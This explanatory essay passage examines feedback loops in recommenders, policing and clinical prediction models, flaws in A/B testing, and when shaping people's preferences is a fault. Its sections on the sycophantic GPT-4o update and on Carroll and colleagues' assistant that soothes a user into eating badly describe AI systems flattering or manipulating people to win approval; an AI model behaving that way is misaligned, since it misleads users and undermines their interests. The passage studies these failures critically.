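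The penalty works in this model because a smaller prediction gives a video less prominence. If a home page uses only the order of the predictions, halving them all changes nothing. For such cases, Hardt proposes rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after every round. He proves that this recovers the right proportions between videos, however strong the positive feedback is, provided it is equal for all videos. If clicks are 90 per cent due to the ranking and 10 per cent due to quality, the model still ends up ordering videos by quality, but this may take many rounds. Hardt's bound on the remaining discrepancy shrinks by a tenth per round, so the bound takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original value.

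If feedback varies between videos, the system can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a dramatic video has 2 independent minutes and a feedback coefficient of 0.8, while a calmer one has 3 independent minutes and a coefficient of 0.5. Without a penalty, they settle at 10 and 6 minutes respectively, so the video with the weaker independent appeal ranks higher. By Hardt's formula, any δ above 0.4 would put the calmer video first, but someone would have to know both coefficients to calculate that threshold.

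Even a correct order may not reflect what people value. The independent part is whatever makes people watch regardless of the prediction, which may be the video's quality but may also be a cliffhanger or an argument that viewers find hard to leave. Goodrow's late nights of random videos would count fully towards it. Even if retraining removes the distortion caused by the ranking, the system may still order videos accurately, but by how hard they are to switch off.

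Changing tastes are a deeper problem. Hardt extends his results to cases where the independent part changes over time, and shows that the first model's influence still fades if feedback stays within the limit. However, the predictions may never settle, because they follow the tastes. The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, that the environment responds to each model as if no other had come before. If months of recommendations have given viewers a habit of watching for 3 extra minutes, and the habit persists whatever the next model predicts, the two-step calculation will count those minutes as independent, giving a total of 5 independent minutes instead of 2.

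### Self-confirming predictions outside media

In predictive policing, police use past crime records to forecast crime and decide where to send patrols. The patrols affect which crimes are recorded, so the forecasts can go wrong even if they don't affect crime itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) considers one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents, and records any crime found there.

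Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in area A and 11 per cent of the time in area B. A fair division of patrols, in proportion to crime, would put about 52 per cent of visits in B. But B's slightly higher rate produces more records, and the system responds by sending more patrols there, which record still more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the visits tends to 100 per cent. Crime continues in A, but hardly anyone is there to record it, so the data increasingly support the forecast.

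Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on data from Oakland, California. One area ended up with all the patrols when its share of the crime justified only 56.7 per cent. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Discarding some of the incidents found by officers worked better, bringing the simulated patrols close to the correct shares. If officers go to an area 90 per cent of the time, for example, the system should drop 90 per cent of the incidents they find there. These results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which the researchers consider generous to the system.

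A medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with better predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

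As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive that long with treatment and 25 per cent without. Before the change, the model correctly predicts 60 and 40 per cent. Afterwards, the actual rates are 60 and 25. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. If the two groups are the same size, this measure rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the centre has lowered survival in one group and so made the two easier to tell apart.

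A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would catch the problem at first, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 25 per cent survive. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 25 per cent, the centre continues to withhold treatment, and the prediction comes true. Retraining has removed the last discrepancy that could have alerted the doctors, and the model is now performatively stable.

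*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a low survival forecast keeps some transplant patients off a machine that does the work of the lungs. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it never uses the machine on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can block learning even when it does not change the outcome. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withholding it still prevents doctors from learning whether it would have worked.

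Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays well calibrated without retraining after doctors start using it, then it has not affected outcomes. Either treatment did not change, or it changed only for patients for whom it made no difference. So we should expect any model that helps to lose some calibration. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model identifies as high-risk, the model may also become worse at distinguishing them from other patients, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw it.

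These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient records, and cover a simple case with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In this case, a model could look accurate and still do harm even when treatment effects were not extreme. To judge such a model by its accuracy, a hospital would also need to know whom it previously treated and whether the predicted outcome was good or bad.

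## Why do experiments and managers miss it as well?

A performatively stable model looks accurate because its predictions help to bring about the outcomes they predict. An A/B test should be better at detecting whether a new version changes its users, because it compares people who have that version with people who don't. But the test will show a difference only if the change stays within one group and appears before the test ends, and a manager will learn of it only if the company measures whatever has changed.

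### Changes that reach both groups

Both groups in a test watch videos by the same creators. If a ranking given to one group leads creators to make angrier videos, and those videos lower satisfaction by 2 points in both groups, the test shows no difference in satisfaction.

Political parties' responses to Facebook's 2018 ranking are a likely example of an effect that experiments miss. Some European parties said the ranking had made them shift their policy positions, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). A test that split a country's users into two groups would not have detected the shift, because both groups had the same parties.

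Effects can also pass between friends. If a new ranking leads one viewer to share more videos, friends in the comparison group will see them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, but that these experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on producers or peers.

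The two versions usually learn from the same data as well. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their model, the outcome for user i is

Y_i = β(z_i) + δ(z_i)·M + Σ_j w_ij·γ(z_i, z_j)

Here z_i is 1 if user i has the new algorithm and 0 if they have the old one. β is the algorithm's direct effect, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is what it gains from each item. The last term adds up what the algorithm learns from users' data. In that term, w_ij is how relevant user j's data are to user i, and γ is how useful those data are, which depends on which algorithm each of the two users has.

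Suppose the new algorithm directly adds 1 minute of viewing per user, and the data it collects would add another 2 minutes if everyone had it. A full launch would then add 3 minutes. In an even split, only half the data come from the new algorithm, and both versions learn from them. Both groups gain 1 minute from the shared data, so the test measures only the direct gain of 1 minute. A test can also overstate an effect. In the worst cases that Brennan and colleagues simulated, an ordinary test exaggerated how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times.

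Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test, in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the change, people engaged more with recent content where their viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

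Stricter separation creates other errors. If each algorithm learns only from its own group, it has less data and may perform worse than it would after launch. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines tests that divide creators as well as viewers into separate markets. On measures of how well new content does, shrinking the market can by itself produce a difference as large as a typical real effect.

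### Tests that end too soon

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and a 2019 paper covering 13 organisations found that most lasted two weeks or less. Yet on social media, according to the experts, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test measures only about 28 per cent of it.

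Some effects even reverse over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of the terms that normally demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube, by contrast, lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. A team that judged the change by watch time at three weeks would have reversed it.

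Advertising has a similar problem. More adverts bring in more money at first, but then people click on them less. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measures "ads blindness", people's growing tendency to ignore adverts on its search pages. According to a blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), this work led Google to halve advertising on mobile devices.

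Retraining can make an effect last beyond the end of a test. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign meant to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent among the users in the campaign, and total use by 2.18 per cent. Luo's team and the platform could see the increase immediately, but it also lasted for weeks after the promotion stopped. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had learned that some users liked celebrity videos and kept recommending related ones. They believe the demand already existed, though the campaign may also have created some of it.

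### People who leave and people whose tastes have moved

Companies often average a measure over active users only. Suppose 50 people watch for 60 minutes a day and 50 watch for 20, so the average is 40. If a new version drives away 25 of the lighter viewers, the average among those who remain rises to about 47 minutes, even though total viewing falls by an eighth. Counting the people who left as zeros would give an average of 35.

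Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that starts showing an advert between streams. They took 14 days of real click records from 41,768 users and added artificial effects. Users shown the adverts clicked more at first, then got used to them, and some left. In the first week, the estimated effect on clicks was +0.32. The long-term effect among active users was only +0.02, which a manager might consider harmless. But the total clicks expected from a user before they left the service fell by 0.70. The size of this loss depends on how many departures the researchers put in, but the example shows how two standard measures can both miss it.

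Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests also tend to include too many heavy users, because anyone who doesn't visit during the test can't take part.

Satisfaction surveys can miss the problem because people's answers depend on their current tastes. Suppose viewers would initially rate a calm feed 7 out of 10 and a dramatic one 5. After six months of the dramatic feed, they rate it 8 and would give the calm one only 5. The comparison group, whose tastes haven't changed, still rates its calm feed 7. The dramatic feed now scores a point higher, although everyone would have preferred the calm one at the start. The survey also leaves out anyone who disliked the drama enough to leave. A ratings-based measure such as YouTube's valued watchtime would have the same problem. How much changing tastes distort real surveys is unclear, because there is little evidence on how much platforms change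 them.

### Twenty small launches

An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, which may already be far from the original. Suppose that each of 20 launches raises watch time by 1 per cent and lowers the quality of viewers' sleep by 0.3 per cent. The company's target doesn't include sleep. Even if its researchers ask about sleep in every test, they can't detect a change smaller than 0.5 per cent, so each launch looks like a gain without a cost. Over 20 launches the changes multiply:

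Watch time: 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

Sleep: 0.997^20 ≈ 0.94

By the twentieth version, watch time is 22 per cent higher and sleep about 6 per cent worse, but no test has detected a problem. Comparing that version with the original would easily reveal the decline in sleep, because it is more than eleven times the detection limit.

Real results vary by chance, so that limit is not the clean cut-off the example assumes. If a measured loss of 0.5 per cent is just large enough to be statistically significant, a true loss of 0.3 per cent will give a significant result in about one test in five, or about four times in 20 tests. A manager who saw those four results months apart, among many tests that found nothing, could easily put them down to chance. But the average loss across all 20 tests would be more than five times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. The company may therefore already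 have the evidence it needs, provided it recorded sleep in every test, but someone has to combine the results.

### How much do large platforms correct for this?

Platform researchers know about these problems, and many think that outsiders exaggerate them. Most participants in the workshop did not consider reversals between short and long tests a common concern, and they agreed that the published literature overstates them because reversals are interesting. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result became significant in the opposite direction. Effects often shrink without reversing. When Pinterest tested badges, for example, the gain in daily users fell from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single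 feature for three months or longer.

This is good evidence that a two-week test usually predicts the direction of a business measure a few weeks later. It is weaker evidence about scope, because two months may be too short for tastes or the supply of videos to change much, and agreement about a launch decision doesn't show that viewers are better off. The experts also named content quality as an area where reversals are more common, and a recommender might sacrifice quality for more absorbing videos. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year. If Netflix's rate of disagreement applied to 10,000 tests, running them for longer would change 500 decisions.

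Sigerson and colleagues, many of whom work for platforms, acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Companies tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large and reserve long tests for their most important features, so the long tests are not a representative sample. Some of these tests keep adding new changes to the treated group, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an effect.

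The paper deliberately leaves out the combined effect of many launches, so it can't show whether something like the 20-launch example happens in practice. Companies can measure this effect by withholding new features from a group of users for a long time, but outsiders rarely see the results. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook's testing platform includes such a group.

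Netflix's paper *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of check. It estimates how much engagement the service would lose without a particular title or model decision, after the recommender substituted its next-best option. In 11 A/B tests that removed rows of titles from the home page, the estimates explained about 82 per cent of the variation in the actual losses. The method can distinguish a good title from one that merely has a good position. However, it measures the contribution of individual titles and model decisions, so it would not reveal how years of launches had affected viewers.

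### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Engineers could have missed this combined effect even if their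 tests had no blind spots, if they tested only one change at a time.

The combined update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Despite this, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

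The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and have volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

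*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail on how the company weighed engagement. One of many candidate updates, called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user.

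The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' judgment.

OpenAI then returned to GG, an update from late March, to keep its improvements in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, it could have shown only how much more flattering HH was than GG. The rollback removed only the flattery that HH had added.

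The A/B test probably missed the flattery more because of what it measured than because of how long it ran. Users began complaining immediately after the launch, so the flattery was visible within days. But the test measured approval and use, both of which flattery can raise. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. In a sample taken after August 2025, when a newer model had become the default, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people, too few to noticeably change an average rating.

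OpenAI still cared whether users came back each day. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people come back because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. The reporting is good evidence that daily return influenced which version OpenAI chose. It doesn't establish that OpenAI trained the model to maximise return visits, and the reward the company says it added was for approval.

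### Do theories of organisations explain the decision?

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law resembles Goodhart's but is about institutions, such as schools that teach to a test. It fits the training of GPT-4o quite well, correctly predicting that giving user ratings more influence would make them less reliable. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were a useful warning. After they became a reward, the model learned to seek approval. However, OpenAI changed other things at the same time and has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. The law also doesn't explain why managers overruled the testers.

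Ordinary incentives may explain that better. In BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content*, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen describes how a data scientist might give up on a long-term improvement because it couldn't show results within three or six months. If OpenAI judged its product teams by daily use, HH had an advantage before anyone discussed its tone. But Haugen was describing Facebook, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewarded the people who approved HH.

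The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a more specific theory, normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Because each flight returned safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, mostly while following proper procedures. In 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle broke apart.

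The decision to launch HH fits Vaughan's theory poorly, because the testers had not come to see the flattery as normal and the company withdrew the update within days. The return to GG fits better, because OpenAI accepted a model that its chief executive considered too flattering. Yet the Times describes this as a trade-off for better maths and coding, which needn't involve any change in what people considered normal. To support the theory, someone would have to show that reviewers objected to a trait in one update and stopped objecting to it in later ones. They would also need to know how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine, because otherwise almost any failure will seem to have had warnings that people learned to ignore.

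Function creep happens when a system gradually comes to serve purposes beyond its original one. In a 2021 article, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops stresses that this transforms what a data-processing system properly does so imperceptibly that people don't get to contest the change in time. OpenAI's use of ratings fits this loosely, since a button for reporting bad replies also became a way to train the model. So does the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm when someone is deciding whether to leave their family than when they want a spreadsheet formula.

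The term would explain these changes if success on the measure had become the reason for using the system more widely, but here it only describes them. Turley told the Times that tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. The number had gained influence. But users seem to have brought their personal problems to ChatGPT on their own, and no public evidence shows that managers encouraged them because the number was rising.

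## When is changing what people want a fault?

Even if a company combined the results of all its tests and learned exactly how years of launches had changed its viewers, it would still have to decide whether the change was a fault. Most people would count worse sleep as a harm, but a change in taste is harder to judge, because teachers, friends and good books also change what people want.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change may not settle whether it was a fault. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits.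 Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her later approval resulted from what the assistant did.

### An old dispute about advertising

Economists argued about this problem long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that as a society grows richer, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them. He thought this happens passively, when people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising.

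Galbraith argued that producers can't justify their output by pointing to wants that the output created. He imagined a man whom demons gave a sudden passion for silk shirts every morning. It would be reasonable to find him silk shirts, however frivolous the want. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. He also inferred that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

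Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) attacked that inference. Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, but he argued that a learned want can still be important. He said Galbraith's reasoning would imply that literature is worth very little, since nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach pupils to enjoy them.

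Both could be right about a video platform. If the platform created the appetite for its videos, extra watch time is poor evidence that the platform serves people better, but it isn't evidence that the videos are worthless either. The owners would need some other way to find out whether people are better served.

Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what people want, because each one competes with all the others and with the example set by the consumer's friends. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants. A recommender has more control than an advertiser had in 1961, since it selects much of what a viewer sees and records the response. Still, the measured effects, such as the small shift in political attitudes in the experiment on X, fall far short of determining anyone's wants. Hayek's concession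 might matter more for a chatbot that someone relies on for most of their advice and company.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected an assumption that Galbraith and Hayek shared, which is that tastes change at all. They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. In their model, people don't want goods for themselves. They want things like music appreciation, which they produce from time and skill:

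M_j = M(t_j, S_j), where S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Here M_j is the appreciation a person gets in period j, t_j is the time spent on music, S_j is the person's skill at appreciating it, and E_j covers education and similar influences. Past listening builds skill, so each hour yields more appreciation. Someone who listens to more music every year still has the same taste for appreciation, but needs less time to get the same amount. Heroin works the other way, because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses bring. If people are unwilling to give up much euphoria as the amount of heroin needed to produce it rises, they take more heroin and get less euphoria from it.

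Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a change in price too. Suppose a buyer believes a $30 shirt will bring her 2 units of prestige, or $15 per unit. If an advert persuades her it will bring 3, the price of prestige falls to $10 per unit and she may buy more shirts. She values prestige as much as before, though her new belief about the shirt may be false.

On this account, a system creates demand for its own output either by making the output easier to enjoy or by changing what people believe about it. It can still harm people by misleading them or by building a habit that gives them less and less. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the people who grew sadder at leaving a chatbot while liking it less come close to having such a habit.

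Stigler and Becker use "harmful" only to mean that past use reduces what a person gets from later use. In their model, a person who foresees this and takes heroin anyway is better off than if someone had stopped her. A critic writing for the Mises Institute asks why heroin users don't take up music instead if everyone has the same tastes, and objects that the model has only moved the differences between people into other variables. The same difficulty arises when one person's behaviour changes over time. We can say that a recommender changed a viewer's taste for angry videos or her capacity to enjoy them, but either way we still have to decide whether the change was bad.

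### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues set out to make that decision precise. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, possible actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change as well. The process is

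⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how a person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the score that a person in that cognitive state would give. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next state of the world, s′, and of the person, θ′, after action a. The system's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges them. If no policy is best by every standard the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

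The paper compares eight notions of what the system should maximise. To see how they differ, suppose that Nadia dislikes reality shows. On each of ten evenings, a recommender can show her one or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0 whatever her taste. She scores a show at −100 while she dislikes them, but the first one wins her over, and from then on she scores them at +100. Without the recommender, she would never have changed. The scores of −100 and +100 come from a similar example in the paper, in which a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

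| Notion | Preferences that count | Score for ten shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those Nadia starts with | −1,000 |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | +800 |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, counting only the next show | −100 for the first show |
| Final reward | Those she ends with | +1,000 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | −1,000 |
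| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves them as they would have been | Ruled out |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | −1,000 or +1,000 |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Ruled out |

Optimising for Nadia's initial preferences would protect her from the shows, but only if the system learned those preferences before she came to love the shows. If it first learned her tastes after that, it would keep showing her the same shows and try to win her back if she lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Regularly asking her again what she prefers might not help, because she would say she loves the shows.

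Serving people's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

With current preferences, the result depends on how far ahead the system looks. Nadia's first show loses 100 points and the second regains them, so changing her taste raises the total score from the third evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of problems with one irreversible preference change. A system that maximises real-time reward and looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterwards can be higher than the best average without it.

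The myopic version would leave Nadia alone, but it would choose clickbait, which scores well immediately and later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system with a longer horizon would count that loss. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some kinds of bad influence but permits others.

Final preferences give the system the most freedom. Even if it could show Nadia only one programme, she would look back on it fondly and score it at +100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising for final preferences, since raters judge a reply after reading it. The chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

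Natural shifts reward and the constrained version both depend on the preferences Nadia would have had without the system. If a friend would have won her over to reality shows after the fifth evening anyway, natural shifts reward would favour showing them from the sixth evening, for a score of +500, and the constrained version would allow it. Both protect people from some unwanted influence, but they forgo improving people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. The constrained version would also stop an AI tutor from giving a pupil a love of novels the pupil would not otherwise have acquired, though Hayek considered instilling such a love a normal part of education.

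The remaining two avoid choosing a moment in Nadia's life. Privileged reward uses whichever preferences the designer considers correct, so the designer has to settle the moral question first. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, first requires "unambiguous desirability", which means that the result must be at least as good as if the system did nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy could improve on by one set of preferences without doing worse by another. Under this rule, a system could influence people only where their earlier and later selves would agree. Nadia's initial self objects to even one show, so the system has to do nothing.

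Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple, and each shows that a notion can fail, not how often it would fail in practice. Having to learn a real person's preferences and how they change would make the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

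The formal description may also leave out what matters most. If we replace Nadia's reality shows with opera or with conspiracy videos, all the numbers in the table stay the same, but many people would welcome the change to opera and condemn the change to conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right notion may sometimes depend on facts the mathematics doesn't contain.

### Taking on a score as a value

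The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen looks for the fault in the kind of value a person acquires. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached their daily Fitbit step count. Value capture happens when someone's surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, of their rich or still-developing values, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it. For example, someone might join Twitter to meet people and end up caring mainly about likes.

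Nguyen contrasts this with the friend who taught him to appreciate jazz. Her taste was only his starting point, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if he had still shared it exactly ten years later. So a value can come from outside without capturing anyone. A step count is a problem because the same number suits an institution or a device far better than it suits each person who adopts it. Nguyen found that he was happier climbing gracefully than climbing the hardest routes, and someone who keeps a measure unchanged doesn't make that kind of discovery.

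Nguyen thinks value capture isn't always wrong, because ready-made values save effort and can motivate people. Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, goes further and argues that an oversimplified value can be essential to someone's long-term interests. One more drink may do an alcoholic little harm, so judging each drink on its merits could lead to many drinks. A rigid commitment to never drinking avoids this. According to a summary from Tampere University, Ridge also warns that such absolutism can backfire by leading people to give up altogether. Neth objects more broadly that all proxies distort our values but also help us make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure, so distortion alone doesn't show that we are worse off.

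The concept also covers only part of what recommenders might do. It fits a creator who starts making videos to share an interest and ends up working for the view count. But Nadia hasn't adopted a score or any other simplified statement of her values, so her love of reality shows would not count, even if the recommender caused it.

### Influence that bypasses reflection

Another approach is to judge how the change came about. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulators typically exploit people's lack of information or biases such as a focus on the short term. Many definitions require trickery or secrecy, but Sunstein's does not, so it can cover a feed whose users know it is designed to keep them watching. He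 likes recommendation algorithms in general, but he wants a legal right not to be manipulated.

This definition explains why a good teacher and a flattering chatbot seem different even when both change someone's mind. It is harder to apply to a ranking. Stigler and Becker point out in a footnote that persuasive and informative adverts can't differ in content, only in purpose or effect. For example, an honest offer to sell a dollar for ten cents is highly persuasive. An auditor therefore can't identify manipulation by looking at the recommended videos. Since a ranking model may have no purpose, the auditor may have to judge by effect alone, and can't tell from a click whether the viewer stopped to think.

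The definition may also miss harm that people knowingly accept. Many people buy a Fitbit so that its numbers will motivate them, and Nguyen thinks the result can be bad for them even if they fully understood and agreed to it. An earlier version of his paper argued that value capture violates autonomy. He dropped the argument after reading feminist critics of idealised accounts of autonomy, and is still undecided whether a better version is possible.

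### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a system's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing. They admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. For a recommender, it could mean a blank page, a chronological feed or no platform at all, and without the platform people might spend the time on a rival that also changes their tastes.

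The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose a viewer spent 20 per cent of her viewing time on reality shows when she joined a platform. She spent 45 per cent under last year's ranking and spends 50 per cent today, but would be spending 30 per cent if she had never joined. Her share is now 30 percentage points higher than when she joined, 20 points higher than if she had never joined, and 5 points higher than last year. All three figures are correct, though researchers would have to estimate the second because nobody can observe what she would have watched without the platform.

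Objective drift is a departure from what a system's owners intended, but those intentions may not provide a clear baseline. An aim such as "match videos to viewers' tastes" doesn't specify when to measure the tastes. If the owners compare the recommendations with viewers' current tastes, which the ranking may have helped to form, they could find a perfect match and no drift, however much the viewers have changed.

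## What would reveal the drift, and what restrains it?

To detect how a platform has changed its viewers' tastes, someone has to compare those viewers with people who used a different system, or estimate how one would have affected the same viewers.

### Keeping some people on the old version

A holdout is a group of people whom a company keeps off a system or its updates for a long time, for comparison. It works like an A/B test that continues after the launch, so it can measure the combined effect of many launches, even when each effect is too small to detect separately. In the example of 20 launches, a holdout would reveal the 6 per cent loss of sleep quality that the separate tests missed.

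The drawbacks are modest. If the holdout contains 1 per cent of users and each launch raises watch time by 1 per cent, the company gives up about 0.1 per cent of its total watch time over the 20 launches. Engineers also have to keep an old version running, and people in the holdout go without any real improvements.

A difference between the groups may come from the people or only from their feeds. The company can find out which by ending the holdout and showing both groups the same thing. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang used this approach at Google to measure ads blindness. After two groups had seen different adverts, both saw the same ones, and any remaining difference in clicks reflected what people had learned. On a video platform, suppose the holdout spends 30 per cent of its viewing time on reality shows and everyone else spends 50 per cent. If the figures become 30 and 42 once both groups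 get the same home page, 12 of the original 20 points came from a change in the viewers and 8 from the feed. The home page would have to ignore viewing histories, because a personalised one would keep recommending more reality shows to the people who had watched more of them.

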